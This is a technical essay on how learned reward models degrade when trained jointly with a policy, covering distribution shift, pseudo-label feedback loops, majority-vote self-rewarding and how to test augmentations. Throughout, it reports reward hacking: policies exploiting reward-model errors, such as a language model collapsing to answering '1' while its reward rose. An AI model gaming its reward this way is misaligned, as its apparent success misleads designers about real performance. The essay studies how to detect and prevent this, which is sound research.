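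The test is harsh because the comparisons came from a very poor policy. A reward model fitted to more varied behaviour might stay accurate for longer. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) fitted a reward model during an initial phase, froze it and then trained the policy on its scores, with ten runs per environment. The frozen model worked where the early data were enough to capture the true reward. They were not enough in an environment called Absent Supervisor, where the policy hacked the reward and collapsed. Reward hacking means exploiting errors in a reward to score highly without doing what the designer wanted, and Ibarz and colleagues also reported it in their Atari experiments.

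That reward model learned from observed numerical rewards, which contained a bonus the agent could exploit. If it had kept training, it would have learned the bonus as well. Updating a reward model therefore helps only if the new information is sound. Christiano and colleagues' later labels were sound because they came from the judge, whereas a pseudo-label on a new clip updates the reward model without the judge checking it.

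Joint training can also produce a reward model that works for the policy trained alongside it but fails to train a new policy from scratch, as McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) showed in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*. How badly it failed could depend on the design of the reward model and on the mix of trajectories in its data. The failure may occur because the data come mostly from the first policy's later behaviour, whereas a new policy starts out clumsy and may improve by a different route. If so, QPA's focus on recent clips could make a reward model less reusable, although Hu and colleagues aimed to train one policy well.

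This failure does not always happen. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used preferences to learn corrections to flawed reward functions, then trained new policies on the repaired versions. Most of the repairs still worked with new random seeds and longer training, and in a simulated pandemic, extra training improved the result. But the number of training steps during the repair could be critical, and the paper recommends training new policies for the same number of steps. Longer optimisation can lead a policy to behaviour that the repair did not cover.

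### Measured accuracy as the policy changes

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why more comparisons of old behaviour may not solve the problem. Let θ_old be the reward-model parameters that best fit pairs from the old policy, and θ_new those that best fit pairs from the current one. By definition,

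$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta_{\text{old}}) \ge L_{\text{new}}(\theta_{\text{new}})$$

where L_new is the expected loss on pairs from the current policy. Unlimited old data would bring the reward model to θ_old, but no closer to θ_new.

Suppose a robot walks best at a speed of 3 and becomes unstable above it, but the reward model can only learn that faster is better or that slower is better. If the old policy walks at speeds between 0 and 3, "faster is better" ranks every pair correctly. Once the policy walks at speeds between 3 and 6, the same rule ranks every pair wrongly, and adding more slow clips would not change that. A more flexible model could learn that the reward peaks at 3, but only if its data included enough fast clips. The argument is therefore strongest for small reward models and large changes in behaviour.

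Ackermann and colleagues show the effect in a toy task where the policy chooses a point on a plane and the true reward is a bumpy surface. The reward network has only four hidden units. It ranked pairs from the initial policy accurately, but its accuracy on pairs from the current policy fell quickly as the policy moved. The true reward rose, then declined. To correct for this, the researchers propose giving more weight to the old comparisons most relevant to the current policy.

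Larger models can also lose accuracy as the policy changes. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) studied image generators that score their own output. When a frozen copy of the scorer ranked images from the current policy, its rankings matched those of an outside panel of models less closely as training went on. For language models, *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) compared a fixed reward model with one continually adapted to the policy's latest responses. The policy trained with the adapted model learned faster and earned more true reward. This evidence is less direct because the gain could also come from other effects of the adaptation method.

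Two other studies from 2026 found little or no decline. *Unlocking the Critic* took its reward from a frozen critic, a network that predicts whether a language model's answer will be correct. It measured the probability that the critic scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one. Over 310 training steps, the trend in this probability ranged from −0.006 to +0.002 per 100 steps and was never statistically significant. These figures cover only the runs that stayed healthy. In some other runs, the policy exploited the critic's bias towards answers of a certain length, and its early gains did not last.

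*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a small language model with a judge that outputs the probability that an answer is correct. Over 100 steps, the judge's average score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true share of correct answers, and the gap did not grow as the answers changed.

These results may differ from the earlier ones because the policies moved less. A robot that learns to walk goes from falling over to a steady gait, while a pretrained language model already writes competent answers and may change much less in 100 or 300 training steps. Both studies that found no clear decline also rewarded correct answers, and the standard for correctness does not change as the policy improves. How far the policy shifts therefore needs to be measured in each system.

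Even a reward model that stays accurate may not help the policy much. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, the policy wrote eight answers to each question and learned from the differences between their scores. In 57% of these groups of eight, the answers were all correct or all incorrect, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from them.

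## When reward errors feed back into later training

Distribution shift can leave a reward model with little training data on the policy's current behavior. The second suspected cause of failure under joint training is a feedback loop, in which reward errors help produce training data that makes those errors larger. Pseudo-labelling is the augmentation most vulnerable to this loop, because it trains the reward model on labels generated by the model itself.

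### How a mistaken bonus grows

Suppose a robot is learning to walk and its reward model overrates crouching, perhaps because a few early labels favoured clips with a low torso. If training uses pseudo-labels, the mistake can grow in four steps:

1. Crouching earns extra reward, so the policy crouches more often.
2. More of the clips in the replay buffer show crouching.
3. The reward model compares crouching clips with upright ones and labels the crouching clips as better.
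4. The next update trains the reward model on those labels, and the bonus for crouching grows.

Distribution shift alone does not involve step 3. The reward model may be just as wrong about crouching because its comparisons contain few examples of it, but new crouching clips do not add wrong labels to the training data. If the policy stopped changing, that error would stay the same size, whereas pseudo-labels could keep increasing it. The two causes can also combine, because the reward model can make more errors when the policy moves into unfamiliar behaviour, and pseudo-labelling then adds its predictions to the training data.

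Step 4 enlarges the error only if the label is more extreme than the model's prediction. If the model gives the crouching clip a 0.8 probability of being preferred and the label is also 0.8, the loss gradient with respect to the reward gap is zero. If the label is rounded up to 1, the gradient has magnitude 0.2 and training widens the gap, even though there is no new evidence about crouching. SURF rounds its pseudo-labels this way.

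### A minimal model

Let e be the size of the mistaken bonus. In each round, self-made labels add a share k of the current error, and fresh judgments remove a share c:

$$e_{n+1} = (1 + k - c)\,e_n$$

The table shows the error relative to its starting size.

| Gain k | Correction c | Multiplier per round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
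| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.11 |

A modest difference between k and c therefore determines whether the error grows sixfold or shrinks to about a tenth. These values are illustrative, and Park and colleagues did not measure k or c for SURF.

In practice, both k and c would vary. While the policy rarely crouches, few pairs show crouching, so k is close to zero. SURF's confidence threshold also keeps k at zero until the model is nearly certain. Once it is, each new label adds little, and the limits on step rewards cap the bonus. A real error would probably grow slowly, then quickly, and then level off. The correction c depends on whether the judge sees any crouching clips. In PEBBLE, the labelling sessions and reward-model updates end when the label budget runs out. The bonus then stops growing, but the policy keeps learning from it.

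The model also leaves out new errors. If each round adds a fresh error b, for example from the judge's mistakes, the equation becomes

$$e_{n+1} = (1 + k - c)\,e_n + b$$

When c is larger than k, the error settles at b/(c − k). With b = 0.02 and c = 0.3, it settles at 0.1 when k = 0.1 and at 0.2 when k = 0.2. Self-made labels can therefore do harm even if the error doesn't keep growing, and a researcher who looked only for a collapse would miss the harm.

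### When repeated retraining settles

In 2020 Perdomo and colleagues introduced performative prediction, a theory of models that change the data they later train on. For example, a traffic forecast can change traffic by sending drivers onto other roads. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* applies the theory to reward models, which affect their own later training data through the policy. A reward model is performatively stable if it stays the same when retrained on responses from the policy it helped train.

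*Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the condition under which repeated retraining converges to a single stable model:

$$\epsilon < \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

- The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit.
- The strong convexity α is the minimum curvature of the loss. A large α means that the data determine the best parameters firmly.
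- The joint smoothness β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the parameters or the data change.

Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/α. With ε = 0.25, α = 2 and β = 4, the factor is 0.5, and ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold. This factor plays the role that 1 + k − c plays in the minimal model.

Neural reward models may not meet the condition. A neural network's loss is generally not strongly convex in its weights, so there may be no positive α. The sensitivity requirement can also fail. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* points out that a small change in the reward model can greatly change the best policy, so fast convergence is not guaranteed. For example, if two gaits have predicted rewards of 5.00 and 5.01, raising the first by 0.02 makes a reward-maximising policy switch from the second gait to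 the first.

A penalty for moving away from the starting policy makes the switch less abrupt. If that policy uses both gaits equally and the penalty has a weight of 0.1, the same change in reward raises the first gait's share only from 47.5% to 52.5%.

Training can still settle when the condition fails. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that a small, stable signal can overcome a model's strong influence on its own data if retraining includes suitable normalisation or regularisation. In joint training, the judge's labels might serve as that signal, but extending these results to a loop like PEBBLE's is conjecture.

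Training the policy and reward model together can also settle on a bad policy. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a 2023 proof by Mandal and colleagues that a policy can be suboptimal even if retraining leaves it unchanged. For example, if the robot only ever crouched and the reward model kept scoring crouching highly, further training could leave both unchanged.

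*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) treats the loop as a game between the policy and the reward model. The reward model minimises its loss on data from the policy, and the policy maximises the reward model's scores. The policy's current outputs therefore affect both its current score and the parameters of the next reward model. An analysis with a frozen reward model leaves out the second effect.

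### Language models that reward their own majority answer

Recent experiments with language models have measured this kind of loop. A model writes several answers to the same problem, and training rewards every answer that matches the most common one, without checking whether that answer is correct. The same network supplies the answers and the votes, so there is no separately trained reward model. These experiments show how self-made rewards can reinforce an error, but they do not measure the effect of adding pseudo-labels to a judge's comparisons.

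In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the small language model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 mathematics problems, with eight answers to each. The average training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996, close to an apparent maximum of 2, while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model answered "1" to almost every problem. About 2.4% of the true answers were 1, which accounts for the remaining accuracy.

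Their mathematical analysis explains how a model can get stuck in this state. The training algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. If five of eight answers agree, those five each get a reward of 1, the others get 0, and the average is 0.625. The update then makes the majority answer more likely, whether or not it is correct. Because all problems share the same network, that answer also becomes more likely on other problems, where it can win more votes. Once all eight answers agree, every reward equals the average and the reward no longer changes the model.

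Ye and colleagues also varied the strength of the feedback by scaling down the part of the update that acts directly on the final answer. Training stayed stable at 25% of full strength, but accuracy declined slowly at 50% and collapsed at 75%. The minimal model produces this pattern when k rises past c, although the experiment did not estimate either value.

A stronger starting model delayed the damage. Qwen3-14B-Base improved from 76.3% to 79.8% and then fell to 75.1%, slightly below where it had started.

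A collapse alone does not prove there was a loop. Ye and colleagues also replaced the vote with existing reward models that score an answer's reasoning steps. Accuracy fell from about 53% to between 0% and 2.2% within about 40 training steps. Those reward models did not learn from their own labels during training, so the policy probably exploited errors they already had.

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence for a loop. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, using true answers, all majority answers, or only the correct majority answers as labels. With all majority answers, performance improved at first and then dropped sharply, but it remained stable when the wrong ones were excluded. The share of majority answers that were correct had been falling before the drop, as would be expected if wrong labels were producing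 more wrong labels.

### Which reward errors do the most damage

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separately measured the average size of the error in self-made rewards, how closely those rewards follow the model's own votes, and whether the errors lean towards rewarding wrong answers or withholding reward from right ones.

Suppose seven of ten answers are 12 and three are 15. A hard majority reward gives 1 to each 12 and 0 to each 15. A softer version gives each answer its share of the vote, so each 12 gets 0.7 and each 15 gets 0.3. The table shows the average error per answer.

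| Correct answer | Hard majority reward | Vote-share reward |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

Under the hard reward, a confident majority produces no error when it is right and the largest possible error when it is wrong. The vote-share reward produces some error when the majority is right, but a smaller error than the hard reward when it is wrong.

Tan and colleagues started from the true reward and added controlled errors to test the three properties separately. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 375,000 synthetic arithmetic samples. Larger errors slowed learning, lowered peak performance and eventually caused a collapse. For errors of the same average size, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. Tying the reward more closely to the model's votes strengthened good updates when the majority was right and bad updates when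 it was wrong.

They then trained with ordinary self-rewarding methods, and the reward errors accumulated and increasingly favoured wrong answers. Combining the votes of several different models reduced all three problems. This method performed 6.2% better than the best self-rewarding method and came within 3.6% of training with true answers.

This asymmetry matters for pseudo-labels on clips because training pushes a policy towards overrated behaviour, which should therefore appear in new clips more often than underrated behaviour. That would make k larger for a mistaken bonus than for a mistaken penalty, though Tan and colleagues' experiments did not involve clips or a separate reward model.

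### Majority votes often help

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed problems with two possible answers. A larger vote makes the majority more reliable if the model is right more than half the time, but more likely to be wrong if the model is right less than half the time. At 40% accuracy, the majority of nine answers is wrong about 73% of the time, and the majority of 101 answers is wrong about 98% of the time.

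Standard majority-vote training of five models on six benchmarks improved final accuracy in 23 of the 30 combinations and lowered it in four. In the other three, training collapsed before the end. The same model could improve on one benchmark and get worse on another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 50.7% to 62.3% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, but fell from 39.5% to 10.9% on the mathematics section of MMLU-Pro.

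Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, found that wrong majorities were more common on harder problems. Majority voting still raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on three mathematics benchmarks from 23.0% to 45.9%. When they gave extra votes to answers that a computer program had confirmed, the average reached 48.8%. On MATH-500, the extra votes added 0.2 percentage points for the easiest problems and 2.0 for the hardest.

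The feedback loop therefore reinforces correct rankings as well as errors. If a reward model ranks most pairs correctly, its pseudo-labels can improve the policy overall while making a few errors worse.

### When exploiting an error exposes it

A policy that exploits a mistaken bonus also produces clips that show the mistake. If the crouching robot fills the replay buffer with crouching clips, a judge has more chances to reject them, and retraining the reward model can then remove the bonus. Christiano and colleagues got better results when they collected labels throughout training, which is consistent with this.

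Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, make a stronger claim. They argue that a reward model can improve by grading the policy's new responses itself, without any new human labels or outside judge. Their method, SAVE, works as follows:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model scores them.
2. An extra output of the reward model estimates the average score that the policy's responses to that prompt should receive. This estimate is the anchor.
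3. Responses above the anchor count as good and those below it as bad. Early in training, SAVE discards responses within about 1.1 points of the anchor. This margin shrinks to zero by the middle of training.
4. The reward model learns to separate the good responses from the bad ones, and the anchor adjusts to the new scores.
5. The policy trains on the updated scores, and the cycle repeats.

The experiments began with a 3-billion-parameter reward model already trained on human and AI preferences. The table gives its average accuracy on six benchmarks. If a method used responses from a policy, they came from a 4-billion-parameter model.

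| Training of the reward model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 76.0% |
| More training on fixed comparisons | 76.4% |
| Highest-scoring response labelled better than the lowest | 76.1% |
| Group's average score used as the anchor | 68.6% |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.5% |
| SAVE with a changing policy | 77.3% |

Letting the policy change added 0.8 points, or 0.3 with a smaller policy. These gains support the idea that a learning policy supplies more useful examples, but they are small, and the results include no measure of variation between runs.

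Simpler self-labelling methods can easily fail. One method labels the highest-scoring response as better than the lowest, and it barely changed average accuracy. In one case, both responses correctly identified a passage's topic as colour cinematography, in different words, and scored 7.719 and 7.469. The method labelled the first as better, which trained the reward model to widen a meaningless gap. SAVE counted both responses as good because they scored above its anchor of 5.375.

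The policies improved as well. On AlpacaEval 2, a test in which an AI judge compares responses, the length-adjusted win rate was 51.7% with the fixed reward model and 53.3% with SAVE. A new policy trained with the finished reward model reached 54.2%, so the improvement was not limited to the policy trained alongside that reward model.

*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) updates a separate reward model partly with comparisons between the policy's outputs before and after a policy update. With only these comparisons, the reward model became slightly worse, although the policy was affected less. Treating the newer output as better is reasonable while the policy is improving, but it rewards exploitation if the policy has started to exploit a reward error.

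### What decides whether an error grows

Wang, Wu and colleagues' theory gives three conditions under which policy training exposes errors that the reward model can then reduce. Training the policy must increase the average squared reward error on the policy's responses, the reward model's training loss must rise with that error, and the penalty for changing the policy must not cancel the effect. They assume these conditions and do not prove that they hold in practice.

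The condition on the loss is the critical one for pseudo-labels, because a confident wrong label barely raises the loss of the model that produced it. The policy may produce a crouching clip that exposes the error, but the error shows up in the loss only if a judge labels the pair.

The number of judgments needed depends on the pseudo-label threshold. Suppose that, for pairs of one crouching and one upright clip, the judge supplies a fraction f of the labels, all favoring the upright clip, and the reward model supplies the rest, all favoring the crouching clip. If all labels carry equal weight, the loss is lowest when the model predicts a probability of 1 − f that the crouching clip is preferred.

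With f at 2%, that probability is 0.98. This is below SURF's usual threshold of 0.99, so SURF stops pseudo-labelling these pairs, and no pseudo-labels contradict the judge's labels. With f at 0.5%, the probability is 0.995 and the error can persist. In general, the judge's share must exceed 1 − τ, where τ is the threshold. A strict threshold therefore makes errors from pseudo-labels easier to correct, but only if the judge sees the relevant pairs. The judge's labels make up at least a fifth of each SURF training batch, but it is possible that none of them involve crouching.

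Wang, Lu and colleagues show how much the choice of judged examples can matter. With Qwen3-4B-Base, they supplied true answers for 20% of the problems and used majority answers for others. The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of labels | Average score |
|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 32.03 |
| True answers for a random 20% | 32.15 |
| True answers for the 20% where they would change the update most | 34.95 |
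| True answers for a predicted high-value 20%, with doubtful majority answers discarded | 37.07 |
| True answers for every problem | 41.14 |

Random checking made almost no difference. Choosing problems by how much the true answer would change the update scored 2.8 points higher than choosing at random, but it required knowing the true answers in advance. The practical version predicted which problems to check and also discarded many unreliable labels, so its larger gain did not come from better selection alone.

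This suggests that in joint training, an error shrinks when enough independent judgments cover the behaviour the policy is exploiting, and can grow when the reward model supplies nearly all the labels for that behaviour. The total number of judgments can be a poor guide to which is happening.

The other augmentations are less likely to cause this kind of growth. Cropped, smoothed and inferred labels all start from a judge's answers, so the reward model's confidence in a mistake does not create more of these labels. Their errors act more like b in the minimal model. For example, cropping can mislabel new clips in similar ways in every session, even when the judge's full-length comparisons are correct.

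SURF's losses when the judge flipped labels are consistent with a feedback loop, but Cheng and colleagues did not report whether the share of wrong pseudo-labels rose during training.

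## How to test an augmentation under joint training

A low true return after an augmented run isn't enough to identify what went wrong. The added labels may be bad enough to harm a reward model in any setting, the policy may have moved away from the clips those labels came from, or the reward model's errors may have affected the data it was later trained on. In a simulated task with a known true reward, a researcher can separate these causes by training the reward model with and without the augmentation in three conditions.

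In *The Alignment Ceiling*, Lambert and Calandra make the general case for isolating one part of the system at a time. Researchers often assume that reward-model training, policy training and evaluation results improve together. If all three change at once, nobody can tell which one produced a result.

### The three conditions

The test starts with a joint run that does not use the augmentation. The researcher saves every step, clip and label in order, along with a copy of the policy at each labelling session. The three conditions are then:

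1. Fixed dataset. Pool all the saved comparisons, hold some back at random, and train one reward model with the augmentation and one without it on the rest. Measure both on the held-back comparisons.
2. Recorded stream. Give the saved comparisons to two new reward models session by session, in the original order. After each session, measure both on fresh pairs of clips from the policy saved at that point. The data change over time, but neither reward model can influence them.
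3. Full loop. Repeat the joint run with the augmentation and compare it with the original.

The fixed dataset should come from the same recording as the stream. A public offline dataset would also differ from the joint run in its clips and its judge, and either difference could explain the result.

The numbers in this table are invented. They are percentage accuracies, measured on held-out comparisons for the fixed dataset and on the current policy's clips at the last session for the other two conditions.

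| Condition | Without augmentation | With augmentation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | 78 | 84 | +6 |
| Recorded stream | 74 | 73 | −1 |
| Full loop | 74 | 62 | −12 |

The effect drops by 7 points between the fixed dataset and the recorded stream, which suggests that changing data reduces it. It drops by another 11 points in the full loop, where the reward model can influence the policy, which suggests that feedback reduces it further. If each effect has a standard error of 2 points and the estimates are independent, the difference between two effects has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the two drops are about 2.5 and 3.9 standard errors. An effect of −12 on the fixed dataset would have meant that the augmentation produces bad labels wherever it is used.

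The two unaugmented models in the lower rows train on the same comparisons, so their accuracies should differ only by chance. A large gap would suggest a mistake in the replay.

Pseudo-labels need an extra control because the reward model trains on its own labels in all three conditions, and the recorded stream blocks only the feedback that runs through the policy. To test whether wrong labels cause the harm, the researcher can keep the pseudo-labelled pairs but replace their labels with the hidden true ones. If the harm remains, the choice of pairs is causing it.

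Besides feedback, a loss that appears only in the full loop can arise because the augmented policy reaches behaviour that the original policy never showed, and the augmentation works badly there. Also recording the augmented run, and training an unaugmented reward model on that recording, helps to identify the cause. If the unaugmented model ranks the augmented policy's clips well, the added labels probably caused the loss. If it ranks them badly too, the judge's comparisons probably do not cover the new behaviour.

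The recorded stream can also be used to train a new policy, but that policy may fail for reasons unrelated to the reward model. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, paired an active agent, which played Atari games, with a passive one that learned from the same data in the same order. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn well from data that were good enough for the active one. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average.

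In a second experiment, the passive agent began as an exact copy of a trained agent and then learned from the frozen original's continued play. It still got worse quickly in all but the easiest games. These agents learned from the true game score, so errors in a learned reward could not have caused the decline. A policy trained on a recording is therefore comparable only with another policy trained on the same recording, not with the live agent.

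Published experiments cover parts of this design. LEASE (Liu et al.) compared offline policies with and without pseudo-labels but did not run the joint loop. SeqRank has improved results both offline and under joint training, but in separate studies with different label budgets, so subtracting one gain from the other would not isolate the effect of joint training.

### What to hold fixed

Both versions should receive the same number of judge's labels at the same sessions, the same number of gradient steps, and the same number of judged comparisons in each batch. The number of gradient steps is easy to overlook because many programs train for a set number of passes over the data. If a program treated each of the 20 crops that Hu and colleagues made per comparison as a separate example, each pass would contain 20 times as many updates.

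Reward scale also affects the results. As Razin and colleagues note, multiplying every reward by c multiplies the variance by c², so they put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Under joint training, one way to do this is to give both reward models the same mean and standard deviation on a fixed reference set of clips. Rescaling on the current policy's clips would hide the failure of a reward model that had stopped distinguishing between them.

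Query selection is harder to control. If the judge labels the pairs on which several reward networks disagree, an augmentation that changes the networks also changes which pairs get labeled. Choosing pairs at random avoids most of this problem, although the policies trained with and without the augmentation will still produce different clips. A later experiment can restore the usual selection method to measure the complete system.

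### What to log in each round

Five measurements help to tell the failures apart:

- On-policy accuracy, on several hundred fresh pairs that carry true labels and never enter training. With 500 pairs and an accuracy of about 75%, the standard error is about 2 points.
- The accuracy of the added labels, whether they come from pseudo-labelling, cropping or inference, against the hidden true reward.
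- The share of training weight on old clips. Confident pseudo-labels barely change the model, so each example should count in proportion to the size of its gradient.
- The reward spread, which is the standard deviation of the model's scores over the current policy's clips after rescaling.
- The true return, alongside the return that the reward model predicts.

The next table gives the pattern each mechanism should produce. These are predictions based on how the methods work, and real runs may show several of these patterns at once.

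| Failure | On-policy accuracy | Accuracy of added labels | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing data | Falls as the policy changes, even on the recorded stream | Can stay high on old clips | Old clips carry much of the training weight |
| Feedback | Falls mainly in the full loop | Falls from round to round | Predicted return rises while true return stalls or drops |
| Crops that remove late successes | Dips when the policy begins to succeed | Dips at the same time | Both may recover once success is steady |
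| Flattened rewards | Stays steady | Stays steady | Reward spread shrinks and true return rises slowly |

Overall accuracy on stored comparisons does not appear in the table because it can rise while accuracy on the current policy's clips falls.

Outside simulation, the true return is usually unknown. The predicted return is a poor substitute, because a policy can raise it by exploiting errors in the learned reward. Lambert and Calandra attribute some of the trouble in RLHF to treating a rising reward as proof of improvement.

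A better substitute is to have people compare clips from the two finished policies without knowing which policy produced which clip. If the augmented policy's true win rate is 60%, about 190 comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the judges err at random on 20% of pairs, the observed win rate falls to 56%, and the same test needs about 540 comparisons. The clips should come from several training runs, because even hundreds of comparisons between two policies are weak evidence of how the method would do in another run.

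Some tasks allow a direct check of the true objective, such as whether a block ended up in the right place. In language-model research, researchers often use a stronger reward model in place of the true objective, as Razin and colleagues did in their experiments. The stronger model must not be used in training, and it will miss any error that it shares with the reward model under test.

### How well offline scores predict the policy

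Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on different mixtures of data. For some prompts, the compared responses came from the 2.8-billion-parameter language model they were about to train, and for the rest they came from an existing dataset. The table gives each reward model's accuracy on both kinds of response and the variance of its rewards over the language model's own responses.

| Prompts with the model's own responses | Accuracy on dataset responses | Accuracy on own responses | Reward variance |
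|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% | 73.2% | 65.6% | 0.616 |
| 50% | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| 25% | 75.4% | 61.6% | 0.438 |
| 0% | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |

Choosing among these models by accuracy on the dataset would have meant picking the last one, even though it was the worst at ranking the language model's own responses and separated them least. Policies trained with reward models like this learned poorly and tended to hack the reward.

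The tests also included a sixth reward model, which ranked every pair correctly but gave all responses similar scores. Across all six models, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after one pass over the training prompts, while accuracy on the dataset had a correlation of −0.51. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. Six models is a small sample, and the sixth, which is artificial, makes accuracy look less useful than it normally would be. Accuracy on the language model's own responses ranked the five ordinary models in the same order as reward variance did.

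High variance is not enough either. In a test of four public reward models, one had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest increase in its own reward, but the true reward did not rise to match because that reward model was inaccurate. The best reward model also differed between language models, so a score that ignores the policy cannot identify the best choice for all of them.

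Zhou and Biyik tested five methods on 12 simulated control tasks, with 60 comparisons per task. The methods differed markedly in log-likelihood, which measures how much probability a reward model gives to held-out preferences, but the policies reached similar returns, averaged over five runs per task.

This may be partly because likelihood measures confidence as well as ranking. Models that give the preferred clip probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 both rank the pair correctly, but their losses on it are 0.11 and 0.51. The tasks may also have left little room for improvement, because the policies matched or did only slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward.

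Zhou and Biyik also trained one policy on the true reward and another with every reward set to zero, to check whether a dataset can be used to judge reward quality at all. If the two policies reach similar returns, the dataset cannot be used to distinguish good reward models from bad ones. This can happen with expert recordings, where an offline algorithm may mostly imitate the recorded behavior. A researcher should train both reference policies first and drop any dataset on which they perform alike.

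Neither study trained the policy and reward model jointly, so changing data and feedback could widen the gap further.

### Label errors that depend on the clips

Many simulated judges flip labels at random, but people are more likely to err on some pairs than on others. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) simulated several such patterns under joint training. One judge erred mostly on pairs of similar clips, another on pairs with very different joint torques, and another on pairs that the current reward model scored almost equally. Other judges combined two of these patterns. Error rates ranged from 10% to 40%, with five runs per setting.

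Robustness to random label errors did not guarantee robustness to errors on pairs that looked similar and had nearly equal predicted rewards. On Cheetah with 40% random errors, RIME, which filters out suspicious labels, earned an average return of 309. When the errors fell on these similar pairs instead, RIME's return was 0.04, while PEBBLE, which has no such filter, averaged 280.

The error rate can also make labels look worse than they are. In a pole-balancing task, a small vision-language model mislabelled 46% of pairs, mostly pairs of nearly identical images. The agent's return was −201, compared with −2,237 when the same percentage of labels was wrong at random (closer to zero is better).

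The experiments also included SURF, Park and colleagues' method. The table shows returns averaged over random errors and seven clip-dependent patterns at a 10% error rate. The last column covers all four error rates, or 32 settings per task.

| Task | PEBBLE | SURF | Settings in which SURF was lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 811 | 574 | 30 of 32 |
| Cheetah | 585 | 384 | 30 of 32 |
| Quadruped | 264 | 220 | 17 of 32 |
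| Sweep Into | 1,070 | 1,017 | 14 of 32 |
| Hammer | 2,219 | 1,935 | 14 of 32 |
| Button Press | 2,567 | 2,783 | 6 of 32 |

SURF did clearly worse on Walker and Cheetah, as it had in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, but on Button Press it did better in 26 of 32 settings. If the two methods were equally good, a split that uneven would occur less than 0.1% of the time. The same augmentations can therefore hurt on one task and help on another, even when the judge makes mistakes on both.

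Li and colleagues suggest that SURF did badly because its pseudo-labels amplified the judge's errors. They did not report how many pseudo-labels were wrong, so this remains a conjecture, and it does not explain the Button Press results. They also did not test with an error-free judge or on a fixed dataset, so we cannot tell from their results how much of the loss on Walker and Cheetah came from joint training.

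The three-condition test should therefore include an error-free judge and at least one whose mistakes depend on the clips. If the mistakes also depend on the current reward model, the recorded stream must keep the labels from the original run, because generating new labels would give the two reward models different judges.

With human labels, it can be unclear what counts as an error. Yang and colleagues found that human labels contradicted the task reward 60% of the time in one dataset and 55% in another. Both datasets come from Adroit, a set of simulated robot-hand tasks, and in both the hand twirls a pen. Random labels would contradict the task reward about half the time. A reward model that reproduced every label in the first dataset would agree with the task reward on only 40% of the labeled pairs.

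Policies trained with their method still scored 70 and 89 on the two datasets, but on the Quadruped tasks, the methods they tested performed worse as the share of flipped labels approached half. The pen policies may have learned more from good recordings than from the labels, or the people may have valued something that the task reward leaves out. A policy trained with zero reward would show how much the recordings contribute on their own. If the people had different goals, true return is the wrong measure, and a new set of human comparisons would be more informative.

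### How many runs are needed

Let σ be the standard deviation of the return between runs and Δ the difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level, the number of runs for each version is roughly

$$n \approx 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Detecting a difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 runs per version, and detecting half a standard deviation takes about 63. When the calculation gives fewer than ten runs, adding one or two is safer because so few runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation.

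The Walker results from Li and colleagues show how much the spread in scores affects the number of runs needed. With 10% random errors, PEBBLE scored 864 ± 87 and SURF 716 ± 64. With the two separate variances in place of 2σ², the formula gives about 5 runs per method to detect that 148-point gap reliably. With 20% errors, the scores were 563 ± 208 and 424 ± 217. The gap was similar, at 139 points, but detecting it reliably would take about 37 runs per method.

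With five runs per version and a standard deviation of 200, a difference must be about 400 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. The maximum Walker return is about 1,000, so a null result from five runs, such as the one for label smoothing, may not rule out a large effect.

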